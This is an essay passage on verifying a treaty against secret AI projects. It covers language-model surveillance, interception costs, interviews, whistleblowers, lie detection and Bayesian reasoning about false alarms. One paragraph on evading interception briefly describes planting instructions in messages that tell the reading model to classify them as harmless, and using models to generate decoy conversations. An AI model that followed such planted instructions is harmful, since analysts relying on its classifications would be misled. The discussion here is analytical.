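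The next step is to transcribe and translate speech, which used to depend on scarce linguists. According to +972 Magazine's March 2025 investigation, *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, the Israeli army's surveillance unit, Unit 8200, already uses small language models to transcribe spoken Arabic and translate it into Hebrew, so commanders who know no Arabic can read the results without going through the unit's language centres. General-purpose models were less useful to the unit because they could handle the formal Arabic of news and literature but not spoken dialects. A state listening for a secret project in rural China might have the same trouble, and would need many recordings of local speech before it could trust the transcripts.

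Language models help most with sorting conversations by topic. A keyword search for "H100" would find chip dealers, students and investors, but would miss a technician who mentions only "the new machines". With a language model, analysts can ask whether the speakers seem to be installing a large number of AI chips. The model can use clues from the whole conversation, such as a complaint about cooling, and can give a reason for its answer. It can also make mistakes that a keyword search could not, such as treating a joke as a plan.

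Analysts then try to link people and events. The older method uses metadata, which records who contacted whom and when, but not what they said. *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2014) explained how the US National Security Agency (NSA) did this with American telephone records. One of 22 officials first had to approve a starting number, based on a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. Analysts could then retrieve every number in contact with it, and repeat the step twice with the numbers they found. If each phone had 100 contacts with no overlap, the three rounds would take in just over a million numbers.

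Anderson pointed out that this kind of chaining must start from a known person and finds only contacts who use the same form of communication. In one of GCHQ's cases, a group of extremists kept switching between methods of communication, and bulk interception turned up an email address that chaining would have missed.

A language model can also connect people through what they say, such as two technicians who never phone each other but both mention the same late delivery. Ori Goshen, co-chief executive of the Israeli company AI21 Labs, told +972 Magazine that the main benefit is finding information scattered across several sources. An officer could ask the model whether two people had ever met. Goshen added that the answers often make no sense.

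By this stage the agency has more names than it can investigate, so it ranks them. A language model can weigh several weak clues together. For example, a chip engineer might stop publishing, move to a town with no chip industry and start asking about transformers. But nobody knows how much weight each clue deserves, because there is no collection of confirmed secret AI projects to learn from. Banks, by comparison, can learn to detect fraud from thousands of confirmed cases.

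Human reviewers are supposed to catch the system's errors. GCHQ's analysts never looked at the vast majority of the items it collected, so a bad ranking could hide a real lead as well as produce a false one. Reviewers may also approve whatever the machine suggests. An earlier +972 Magazine investigation described Lavender, a program that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants for bombing. The army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time, but sources described the human check as a "rubber stamp". To verify a treaty, reviewers would at least need to hear the original recording, and a second linguist should translate it without seeing the model's version.

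### The cost of reading everything

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A 2007 study of American and Mexican students who wore small recorders found that they spoke about 16,000 words a day, or roughly 21,000 tokens. In 2025 OpenAI and Google each sold a small model that could read a million tokens for $0.10. At that price:

21,000 tokens × $0.10 per million ≈ $0.002 per person per day

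$0.0021 × 365 days × 1 billion people ≈ $770 million per year

This is about 1% of what the United States spent on its national intelligence programme in 2024. The cost is proportional to the price per token, so using a better model at $1 per million tokens would cost $7.7 billion.

The officer who said he led the project at Israel's Unit 8200 spoke of "psychotic amounts" of intelligence, and one source told +972 Magazine that the unit had trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic. Five million people speak that many words in about 30 hours. At $0.10 per million tokens, a model could read the whole collection once for $13,000 if Arabic takes as many tokens per word as English, or perhaps $40,000 if it takes three times as many.

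Besides reading the transcripts, someone has to transcribe and store the audio. At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take about 107 minutes to say. The table uses commercial prices from 2023 to 2025, which may have fallen since.

| Task, for a billion people | Assumed price | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the transcripts once | $0.10 per million tokens | $0.8 billion |
| Writing a 500-token summary per person per day | $0.40 per million tokens | $0.1 billion |
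| Storing one year of compressed audio | $0.02 per gigabyte per month | $1.1 billion |
| Transcribing the audio | $0.006 per minute | $234 billion |
| Transcribing it at a hundredth of that price | $0.00006 per minute | $2.3 billion |

The commercial transcription price is what OpenAI charged in 2023 for Whisper. Anyone can also download and run this model, so a government with its own computers would pay far less than $234 billion. But even at a hundredth of the price, transcription would cost three times as much as reading.

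The table also leaves out translation, repeated searches, analysts' salaries and the cost of getting access. If the system selected one person in 10,000 each day and an analyst spent ten minutes on each, the agency would need about 2,000 analysts on every shift. On the other hand, the 16,000 words include face-to-face conversation, which a wiretap does not collect, so a telephone-only system would have less to process but would miss most of what people say. A large state could still afford such surveillance, so cost is no longer a good reason to dismiss the 2009 suggestion.

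### What bulk collection has achieved

Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes. In January 2014 it reported on the NSA's collection of nearly all the call records of certain American telephone companies. After classified briefings and a demonstration of the system, the Board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. The suspect was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found them anyway.

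The records had been useful in two smaller ways. They gave investigators more leads about the contacts of existing suspects, though these largely duplicated the FBI's own work. They also showed that some foreign plots had no connection to the United States. The Board doubted that the second benefit justified collecting everyone's records. Showing that a suspicion is unfounded would be worth more under a treaty, because it could keep the agreement from collapsing over a rumour.

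Anderson reached a much more favourable conclusion about GCHQ two years later. Just under half of GCHQ's intelligence reports drew on bulk interception, and the share was higher for counterterrorism. GCHQ gave the review team 13 case studies and internal documents for most of them. After attacks in France, the agency used intercepted data to sort through some 1,600 leads. In Afghanistan, it located kidnapped hostages within 72 hours, then learned from the content of intercepted messages that they were in immediate danger, which led to their rescue. In another case, analysts identified members of an extremist cell from patterns of behaviour, and Anderson believed nobody would have discovered them otherwise.

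These findings conflict less than they seem to. The American programme collected only metadata, mostly about people in the United States, for one purpose, whereas GCHQ collected foreign communications, including their content, for many purposes. Metadata was still GCHQ's main source, but two-thirds of its most valuable reporting from intercepted material was based on content. Language models are most useful with content, so GCHQ's experience is the better guide to what they might add.

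Anderson's review is still weak evidence that bulk interception could find a secret AI project. GCHQ chose the cases. Liberty (2021), a British civil liberties group, objected that the review accepted an operational case for the powers without testing whether they were necessary, and that requiring security clearance had narrowed the pool of reviewers and favoured people with ties to the state. Anderson examined alternatives to interception in each case, but he found that the agencies made little attempt to measure how often interception failed. Managers told him that analysts whose search found nothing would keep searching until they succeeded. The 13 cases dealt with terrorism, crime, cyberattacks and military operations, where the targets usually had no state to protect their communications, and none concerned a government's hidden weapons programme.

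### Language models inside intelligence agencies

Sotala and Yampolskiy cited James Miller's observation that intelligence agencies were already investing heavily in AI to analyse surveillance data. In the best-documented recent example, the Israeli army set up a team to adapt the technology behind ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in 2022. OpenAI refused to let Unit 8200 integrate its model into an offline system, and the team made little progress until October 2023, when the Gaza war brought in reservists from technology companies. Three Israeli security sources confirmed to +972 Magazine that the unit was building its own large model. The model was still in training in late 2024, and the magazine could not establish whether the army had begun to use it.

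The army was already using the smaller models to pick out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or a wish to attack soldiers or settlers, and had used some to predict who might throw stones. Sources said that these tools, together with large-scale surveillance, had considerably increased the number of arrests. This is evidence that language models can turn a mass of recordings into a list of names. The arrests are only weak evidence that the names are right, because a vague suspicion was often enough to hold someone without trial, and one source said that a commander might simply want 100 arrests a month.

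American agencies have disclosed much less. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the NSA's cybersecurity chief expected AI to do "much faster" work that now takes days or weeks. In August, the agency was taking a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Access for testing does not show that the NSA uses those models on intercepted calls, but outside lawyers already treat such use as an issue. *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (Patel, 2026) argues that language models weaken the protections that surveillance rules give Americans.

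In Britain, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to make sense of vast amounts of public and private data. According to the report, the tools can probably map relationships, predict people's movements and identify targets, and they may change surveillance as much as the spread of the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s. The wording is cautious because the agencies reveal so little. No agency has published how many real targets its language models find or miss, so any claim about their accuracy in this work is a guess.

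### How a project could avoid interception

Encryption is the most obvious obstacle. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and receiver's devices can read a message, so an agency that taps the cable between them gets no readable text for a language model to analyse. In 2016 Anderson thought that encryption and anonymous devices might be making bulk interception gradually less useful, except in defence against cyberattacks. An agency can still see some metadata, and it can hack a device to copy messages before encryption or after decryption, which GCHQ expected to do more often. But hacking takes more effort per target than copying traffic from a cable, and it works best when the agency already knows whose phone it wants.

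The staff could also avoid electronic communication. A government could house everyone on one site, ban personal phones and let people discuss the work only in person. During the Second World War, the American scientists who designed the atomic bomb lived in a guarded town at Los Alamos, where censors read their letters. These measures did not stop spies who had access to the secrets from passing them on. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) note that extensive infiltration of the Manhattan Project helped the Soviet Union build its own bomb by 1949.

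A sudden lack of communication can also point to a secret project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that their governments must be working on a bomb. AI could watch continuously for researchers who stop publishing or stop using their phones in the same month. A careful government would plan for this, perhaps by continuing to publish old results under the absent researchers' names or by recruiting people whom nobody was watching.

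State protection makes a secret project easier to hide. An ordinary criminal has to use the same telephone network as everyone else, but a government can give its project separate cables, false company names and a believable explanation for its electricity use. It can also order the telephone company to alter or delete records. Wasil and colleagues expect a cheating state to use secrecy measures and keep the organisation small, which leaves fewer people who might give it away.

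A government that expects a rival to intercept its communications may also try to mislead the rival. People working on a secret project could use code words. A language model may flag a conversation about "bread deliveries" that makes no sense for a bakery, but it is much less likely to do so if the speakers really run one. The state could also plant conversations about an invented project hundreds of kilometres from the real one. A language model can write thousands of plausible conversations for little more than it costs another model to read them. Messages might also contain instructions telling the model that reads them to classify the text as harmless. Developers have made models less vulnerable to such instructions but have not eliminated the problem.

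A project that bans phones to evade interception has trouble recruiting, and the researchers it most needs are those whose disappearance would attract attention. The larger the project, the more often someone will break the rules. Interception therefore has some chance of catching a careless project of a few thousand people, but a disciplined team of fifty might never send a message useful to investigators.

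### Listening at home and abroad

The $770 million estimate assumes that the agency already has everyone's words. A government can come close to collecting them all in territory it controls. The NSA's telephone programme worked because a court order required American companies to hand over new records every day. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* reports that Israel's control of telecommunications infrastructure in the Palestinian territories has long enabled it to intercept calls there. From 2022, a system on Microsoft's cloud platform let Israel's Unit 8200 store a huge number of these calls for long periods.

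Even there, the unit depended on a foreign supplier. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) reproduces a report that Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some of its technology after journalists revealed the system, which had collected millions of calls a day.

Communications inside a rival's territory are much harder to collect. American intelligence cannot order a Chinese telephone company to hand over its records, and a call between two Chinese towns may never pass through a cable that the United States can tap. Anderson describes smaller obstacles of the same kind. Foreign companies may respond slowly or refuse, and the internet splits each message into packets that can take different routes, so an agency that taps one link may get only part of it. The communications an agency does collect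 from a rival are also a biased sample, with too many international calls and too few conversations between officials on protected lines.

This is a problem for the 2009 suggestion. Cheap, nearly complete monitoring is possible mainly within a government's own country, where it could help the government find a company or a group of researchers breaking the treaty. But the government might itself be hiding a project, and it would be unlikely to report itself. A foreign agency would have a motive to expose the project but only partial access. *Verification for International AI Governance* similarly finds that states cannot reliably get detailed knowledge of one another's computing without cooperation, although intelligence work can show in broad terms what a rival is building.

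States could agree to share the recordings or let a joint body search them. Each state would then give the other access to the private conversations of its officials, soldiers and business leaders, which is a far larger concession than allowing a visit to a data centre.

### Interviews

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly hold semi-structured interviews with AI developers' staff, asking everyone the same main questions but following up on answers where useful. They propose this partly because a determined government could block employees from contacting inspectors on their own. If everyone is interviewed routinely, an employee can also reveal something without drawing attention by asking for a meeting.

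The number of people to interview may be manageable. MIRI guesses that 500 researchers account for most progress on leading algorithms, so seeing each of them once a year would mean about ten interviews a week. An interviewer could ask what the researcher worked on last month, which cluster they used and who has recently left the team. Inspectors can check these answers, so they don't have to rely on how honest the researcher seems. For example, if a researcher mentions a cluster of 2,000 chips, inspectors can look for it in the inventory and find that it is missing.

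AI could help inspectors analyze interviews without intercepting any communications. A language model could compare hundreds of transcripts, flag that three people gave different dates for the same training run, and suggest questions for the next interview. It could also check the answers against travel records and chip logs if the treaty gave inspectors access to them. Well-rehearsed staff might all give the same false account, though identical wording would suggest they had rehearsed it.

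The United Nations tried private interviews in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. The Security Council had given weapons inspectors the right to speak to Iraqi scientists alone, but many scientists would agree to an interview only if an official or a tape recorder was in the room. Several governments saw this reluctance as a sign of guilt. After the American-led invasion, investigators found no significant stockpiles of forbidden weapons and no active nuclear programme. The scientists had good reason to fear their own government whether or not they had anything to hide, so their refusals were weak evidence that Iraq had such weapons.

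Interviewers would face the same problem in any country where a researcher's family remains within reach of the security services. Holding interviews abroad and bringing families along would help, but the host country would risk permanently losing some of its best scientists, and it could reasonably suspect the inspectors of recruiting them.

### Whistleblowers

Insiders have sometimes revealed what technical surveillance could not. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly built up a programme with tens of thousands of employees. Western agencies had suspicions for years, but they grasped its scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989. An insider may take a long time to come forward, however, and a 17-year delay like this one would be far too long for a treaty on AI.

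Governments can try to shorten the wait. Wasil and colleagues recommend anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and rewards for information that proves correct. Their model is a US Securities and Exchange Commission programme that pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties resulting from their information. Three people shared $83 million from a $415 million settlement after reporting that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion of customers' money a day.

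In that scheme, the company's penalty covers the reward. A treaty body could not count on collecting a fine from a government that had broken the treaty, so member states would have to provide the money in advance. The reward would also need to include resettlement in another country. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who gave a British newspaper details of Israel's nuclear weapons programme in 1986, spent 18 years in prison after Israeli agents abducted him from Italy.

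An anonymous channel must also hide that someone used it. A government that monitors its own telephone network with AI could search for citizens who contact the inspectorate, using the same methods that the inspectorate hopes to use against secret projects. Interviews in person avoid this problem, and so does a channel that resembles a service millions of people use every day, as long as the government cannot tell the two apart.

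Large rewards may attract invented stories, and a hostile government could send false defectors to waste inspectors' time or direct them towards a rival's military sites. Inspectors would need to check each report against other evidence. There may also be fewer informants, because a project that replaces most of its engineers with software has fewer people who might develop doubts.

### Lie detection

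Shulman is also said to have raised lie detection as a way of checking agreements on AI. A search that finds no secret project may have missed one. A reliable lie detector would let an honest government quickly show that it has none, because inspectors could question the few officials who would have to know about such a project.

No existing method of detecting lies is nearly good enough. The polygraph records a person's breathing, sweating and blood pressure. In the usual test, the examiner compares the reactions to questions about the suspected act with those to other questions that make most people uneasy. In 2003 the US National Research Council reviewed 57 studies and found a median accuracy index of 0.86, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.86 means that if a liar and a truthful person both took the test, the liar would have the more suspicious result 86%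 of the time.

Most of those studies were laboratory experiments about one specific event, such as a staged theft, and the participants had no training in beating the test. Screening large numbers of officials for an unknown offence is harder. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to rely on for security screening of government employees, because a test strict enough to catch most spies would also flag a great many innocent people. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to the Soviet Union.

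Researchers have also tried to detect lies with brain scanners, on the theory that lying requires extra mental effort. Many of these studies repeated the older polygraph experiments with a new measuring device, so they had the same weaknesses. They also did not establish how well the method would work on someone trying to defeat it.

AI methods for detecting lies mostly analyse words, voices or faces. People distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time on average, so they are a low standard for comparison. In a 2023 experiment, Riccardo Loconte and colleagues trained a language model on true and false statements about opinions, memories and plans. It reached about 79% accuracy on new statements of the same kinds. When they trained it on two kinds and tested it on the third, its accuracy fell to about chance. A model trained on everyday lies may therefore be useless for detecting an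 official's lies about a secret data centre.

In a 2024 experiment led by Alicia von Schenk, a language model identified false statements about people's weekend plans with 67% accuracy. General-purpose models not trained for the task can be badly biased. In experiments that David Markowitz and Timothy Levine published in 2025, AI judges recognised 85.8% of lies in one setting but only 19.5% of truthful statements. If half the statements were lies, overall accuracy would be about 53%. Newer models may do better, but better reasoning doesn't help much if honest and dishonest people give the same answer in the same way.

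Such a system is also hard to test under realistic conditions. Experimenters usually tell volunteers to lie and pay them a little if they succeed, whereas a weapons scientist may have rehearsed for months and may face prison for telling the truth. Researchers rarely know for certain who was lying in real interrogations, so they have few reliable examples for training or testing.

Compartmentalisation would limit what even a perfect lie detector could reveal. The managers of a secret project could tell their technicians that the chips forecast the weather, and a technician who believed this could honestly deny having worked on forbidden AI. Inspectors would need to question the people who knew the real purpose. There might be only a dozen of them, and the government would decide whether inspectors could interview them.

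## Weighing the signals: false alarms, missed projects and time to detection

Warm buildings, intercepted calls and evasive answers in interviews are all weak evidence of a secret project. A government would soon wreck the treaty if it accused its rival over every such sign, but it might never act if it waited for proof. Analysts therefore have to check each alert for a simple mistake, then look for evidence of another kind. If they are still suspicious, their government asks the other state to explain and finally to admit inspectors. In the agreement that Daley imagines between the United States and China, a joint technical body would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request access when the evidence pointed to a violation. Both governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be.

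Sometimes a government cannot show its best evidence. If it learned of a hidden site from a spy, describing the site in detail might expose the spy. *Verification for International AI Governance* calls this the disclosure dilemma. A government may therefore be certain of a violation and still fail to convince its allies.

### Why most alerts are false

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an alert should change an estimate. In its odds form:

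odds of a secret project after the alert = odds before the alert × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The odds before the alert are the number of sites with secret projects divided by the number without, so they depend on the base rate. The hit rate is the share of secret projects that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of innocent sites that it flags. The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false alarm rate, and it measures how strong the evidence is. An alert with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence, because the detector flags both kinds of site equally often.

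Suppose a country has 10,000 sites big enough to matter, and two of them contain secret projects. A program examines satellite images of all of them, with a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%:

2/9,998 × 0.95/0.01 ≈ 1/53

The program therefore flags about 100 sites without secret projects and, on average, 1.9 sites with them, so only about 2% of flagged sites have one. It would also flag about 100 sites in a country with no secret projects, so a long list of flagged sites is not evidence that a state is cheating.

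In practice nobody knows the base rate, so two officials who agree on the program's accuracy can still disagree about whether to worry about a flagged site. An official who believes the rival has 20 hidden sites should put the chance that a flag is correct at about 16%. One who sees only a one-in-ten chance that the rival has even one hidden site should put it at about 0.1%.

A 2% chance that a building houses a secret project may be enough to justify a quick check, such as looking up who owns it. At odds of 1 to 53, a visit makes sense if the benefit of finding a real project outweighs the burden of 53 needless visits. Few governments would impose sanctions at those odds, because the sanctions would nearly always punish an innocent state.

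Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of a verification system to fail as the compute needed for a violation falls and projects get smaller. There are more small buildings to check, which lowers the base rate, and more of them look like the target, which raises the false alarm rate. A site with 100 chips needs cooling units like those on 43% of American commercial buildings. A detector relying on those units would have a likelihood ratio of at most 2.3, even if it never missed a site.

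### Combining signals

Suppose analysts also have a program that checks electricity records, and it is as accurate as the one that examines images. If the two programs make their mistakes independently, the analysts can multiply the likelihood ratios:

2/9,998 × 95 × 95 ≈ 1.8

Odds of 1.8 to 1 mean that a site flagged by both programs has about a 64% chance of containing a secret project. On average, the analysts are left with 1.8 sites that have a secret project and one that doesn't, which is few enough to visit. But requiring both flags misses more projects, because each program alone catches 95% of them and both flag only about 90%.

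Independence is a strong assumption. A cold-storage warehouse has heavy cooling equipment and draws a steady load all night, so both programs could wrongly flag it. If the electricity program flags half of the innocent sites that the image program flagged, about 50 innocent sites remain on the list and the chance that any given site on it is guilty is only 3.5%. Scher and Thiergart similarly warn that methods of detecting underground construction may be unable to tell a data centre from anything else built underground. Using two such methods would make analysts more confident that something had been built, but wouldn't show what it was for.

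It helps to combine evidence that fails for unrelated reasons. A cold store may look like a data centre from above, but it doesn't employ chip engineers, so an intercepted call about installing processors would add much more than another heat measurement.

A state could use decoys to create false alarms. If it fits 20 ordinary warehouses with large cooling towers and runs heaters inside them day and night, both programs may flag all 20. The list then contains about 23 sites, and the chance that a given site houses a secret project drops from 64% to 8%. Decoys cost money, though, and inspectors who found one would ask why it was built. The 1972 US-Soviet arms treaties banned deliberate concealment that hindered verification by satellite and other national technical means, and an AI treaty could ban decoys in the same way.

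### How long can insiders keep a secret?

People who work on a secret project may give it away, by accident or on purpose. The simplest model assumes that each of them has the same chance, p, of doing so in a given year, and that they act independently. One person then keeps quiet for the year with probability 1 − p, and all n of them do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of exposure within the year is:

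1 − (1 − p)^n

Under this model, if p is 0.5%, a project with 500 staff has about a 92% chance of exposure each year, while a project with 20 staff has about a 10% chance.

The 0.5% is only an assumption. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate p from three secrets that came out. They were the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men's syphilis untreated, and a scandal over misleading forensic evidence at the FBI. For each one, Grimes took the largest plausible number of insiders and assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave deliberately low values of p, between about 0.0004% and 0.0245% a year. The yearly chance of exposure depends enormously on which value is right:

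| Insiders | p = 0.0004% | p = 0.0245% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 10% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 12% | 92% |
| 5,000 | 2% | 71% | Nearly 100% |

Grimes wanted to show that some popular conspiracy theories are untenable. Even with the lowest value of p, a faked Moon landing known to all 411,000 people who worked for NASA in 1965 would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years. In the full model, Grimes treats 1 − (1 − p)^n as the expected number of leaks per year and uses that number to calculate the chance of exposure over time. For small groups, the results are similar to treating 1 − (1 − p)^n as the chance of a leak within a year. But the expected number can never exceed one, so in this model even a million talkative insiders would have a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year.

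The paper drew heavy criticism. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, objected that the numbers of insiders were guesswork, noting that for PRISM Grimes had counted the NSA's entire workforce. Robbins also pointed out that some of the curves fell over time as insiders died, which would mean that an exposed secret could become secret again. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the formula for groups whose size changes. This did not affect the main results, because they were calculated with a constant number of insiders.

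Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, made the broader objection that all three cases are secrets that were exposed. Nobody can count the secrets that never came out, so the true p may be lower than this sample suggests. Hagen also reports the philosopher M Dentith's argument that none of the three people who revealed the secrets was a conspirator. They worked for the institutions involved but had discovered what others were doing.

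Counting whole agencies, by contrast, lowers the estimate. Grimes counted 500 people in the FBI case, though only 28 were directly involved in the misleading hair analysis. If only those 28 could have talked, the same calculation would give a p of about 0.44%, almost exactly the figure in the example above. The model is useful for comparing a large project with a small one, but it cannot give a treaty body a reliable probability for either.

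Research on whistleblowers gives some reasons why insiders might stay silent. Beri and Baker (2026) found that between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers they studied suffered retaliation and that only 13% reported anonymously. They tended to approach more independent outsiders as the process went on. In a secret state project, an employee who started by complaining to a manager might never reach an outsider. Someone also has to believe the leak, and Hagen points out that confessions often fail to settle anything because so many are false.

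### Finding a project in time

A secret project may only need to stay hidden until it succeeds. Hagen takes this point from the philosopher David Coady, who argued that exposure does not make a conspiracy a failure if the conspirators already have what they wanted. For a treaty on AI, a high chance of eventually exposing a secret project could therefore be worth very little if the exposure comes after the project has succeeded.

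Suppose the hidden site with 10,000 chips, which trains a model for 180 days, has 500 staff, p is 0.5% and leaks are equally likely at any time of year. The chance of a leak before training ends is about 71%. But if the other state needs 90 days to check the story, demand an explanation and get inspectors to the site, only leaks in the first 90 days help. The chance of one in that period is about 46%, or about 2% with 20 staff. These figures somewhat understate the chance of detection in time, because builders and suppliers could give the project away before training starts. But a state that had prepared the site before signing the treaty would already be past that stage.

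Nuclear inspectors have the same concern. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) describes the core purpose of IAEA verification as the timely detection of diverted material in significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about one month, because a state could quickly turn it into a bomb. *Verification for International AI Governance* says more generally that the time a state needs to build a weapon affects how often others must inspect.

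For AI that time is uncertain and probably shrinking. Daley warns that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning." Inspectors can seize chips, but a copy of the model could be on a few hard drives anywhere in the country. Daley therefore wants chips to produce evidence of their use during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious sites, and penalties that increase in steps.

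The speed of detection also affects whether a state tries to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* compares a treaty to a repeated game in which each player can punish the other for breaking the rules. A state benefits from cheating for as long as others don't notice, so faster detection reduces what it can gain. This reasoning assumes that the game has further rounds. A state that expected a secret project to give it a permanent advantage would care much less about later punishment.

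*AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, includes a secret Chinese project that must stay hidden and progress fast enough to win. The group puts the project's chance of success below 10% and concludes that it would not be worth attempting. One reader objected that China might gain anyway, because the agreement would slow the United States in the meantime.

### When a search finds nothing

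A state can show that it has a data centre by letting inspectors in, but it has no comparable way to show that it has no others anywhere in its territory. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof, and the burden is as heavy for an honest state as for a dishonest one.

Finding nothing is still evidence that there is no secret project, and Bayes' rule also gives the strength of that evidence. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that its rival has a secret project. It carries out a search that would find such a project 90% of the time and would clear every innocent site after investigation. If the search finds nothing, the odds fall to 1 to 40, a chance of about 2.4%. If the search would find a project only half the time, the chance falls less, to about 11%.

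Repeating a search helps only if each attempt has a new chance of success. Five independent searches with a 50% hit rate would bring the suspicion below 1%. But if the project is in a mine that satellites cannot see into, the fifth set of images adds nothing to the first. An honest state should therefore want its rival to use several kinds of evidence, even though this means giving up more of its own privacy.

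The number of projects a system misses also depends on how often states try. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) multiplies the rate of secret attempts by the chance that each one escapes detection. With one attempt every ten years and a 10% chance of escape, about one project per century would go undetected. The paper takes the 10% from IAEA modelling standards, which aim for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion. It then applies the same figure to undeclared enrichment, which is doubtful because an undeclared plant, like a hidden AI project, is much harder to detect than a diversion.

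An inventory of chips can at least bound how many chips a search might have missed. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an AI Futures Project estimate that investigators could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of today's 20.2 million leading AI chips would be about 300,000. Any secret chip production would add to that figure.

### How much certainty is enough?

In the test ban talks of 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. An example with invented numbers shows why seismologists could not settle the matter. Suppose instruments recorded 70 doubtful tremors in the Soviet Union each year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three inspections would give a 4% chance of visiting the right place, and seven would give 10%. If five of the tremors were secret tests, the chance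 of visiting at least one would be 20% with three inspections and 42% with seven.

Real inspectors would do better, because they would go to the most suspicious places. But there is no set number of inspections at which a treaty becomes safe. A 20% risk of exposure might deter a government that had little to gain from testing, but not one that badly wanted a new warhead.

Opponents of a nuclear test ban could also exploit real technical doubts. Exploding a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity weakens the tremor it causes. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, explains that nobody knew how practical this was, which depended on the geology, the difficulty of construction and whatever other traces the work would leave. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the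 ban. Supporters stressed the difficulty of the trick and the consequences of being caught. Daley expects the same dispute over AI, in which some demands for better detection serve mainly to defeat an agreement.

Daley also describes how such demands can become self-reinforcing. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival with more doubt. The rival's domestic critics use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. Better AI can speed up this cycle because it extracts more from whatever inspectors collect, including secrets unrelated to the treaty.

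States have accepted very different standards of verification in the past, depending on what they thought a cheater could gain. According to *Verification for International AI Governance*, they did not agree to the Chemical Weapons Convention until they had solved the problem of verification, which took decades. They accepted the Biological Weapons Convention without a verification system, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. Governments that expect AGI to be decisive will probably want something closer to the standard for chemical weapons.

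Panda and McKeon, who come from nuclear policy, argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. They accept that this is difficult, because the more dangerous a technology is, the harder it is for a government to dismiss the worst case. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. But no inspections can rule out every imaginable scenario, and a government that insists on certainty will end up with neither an agreement nor inspections. In their account, politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has.

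The American negotiator Paul Nitze offered a more practical standard in 1988, when he told the Senate that verification was effective if the United States could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side its benefit. This standard allows for small undetected violations. It suits an AI treaty with a large safety margin, but not one under which a single undetected training run could be decisive.

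The wording of the standard of evidence also matters. The discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a post from the AI Futures Project, quotes an estimate that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before a deal could divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The group says it remains very uncertain about secret projects. Unambiguous evidence is a demanding standard, and American analysts might well have strong suspicions long before they had it.

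### What AI changes

AI makes it much cheaper to examine each case, so a government can examine many more, but this does not automatically make a flagged case more likely to be real. If the image program is extended from 10,000 large sites to a million ordinary buildings and finds no additional projects, the same 1% false alarm rate produces 10,000 false alarms instead of 100. The chance that a flagged building contains a secret project falls from 2% to about 0.02%. Screening intercepted calls can produce even more false alarms. If 500 people in a population of a billion work on a secret project, a program that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand will list 475 people who work on the project and about a million who don't.

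Saving analysts' time is more useful after the first alert. If investigating a flagged site takes an analyst a week, 100 sites would take one analyst about two years. AI could cross-match the records for all of them within days. If errors in those records have different causes from errors in the satellite images, this could shorten the list enough for people to check. Running another copy of the same model on the same images would add very little, since it would tend to make the same mistakes.

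A state hiding a project can use AI too. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and accessible but also spread so much noise and disinformation that human sources will become more important. In terms of Bayes' rule, disinformation raises the false alarm rate, and a well-placed human source can supply evidence that no number of satellite images can.

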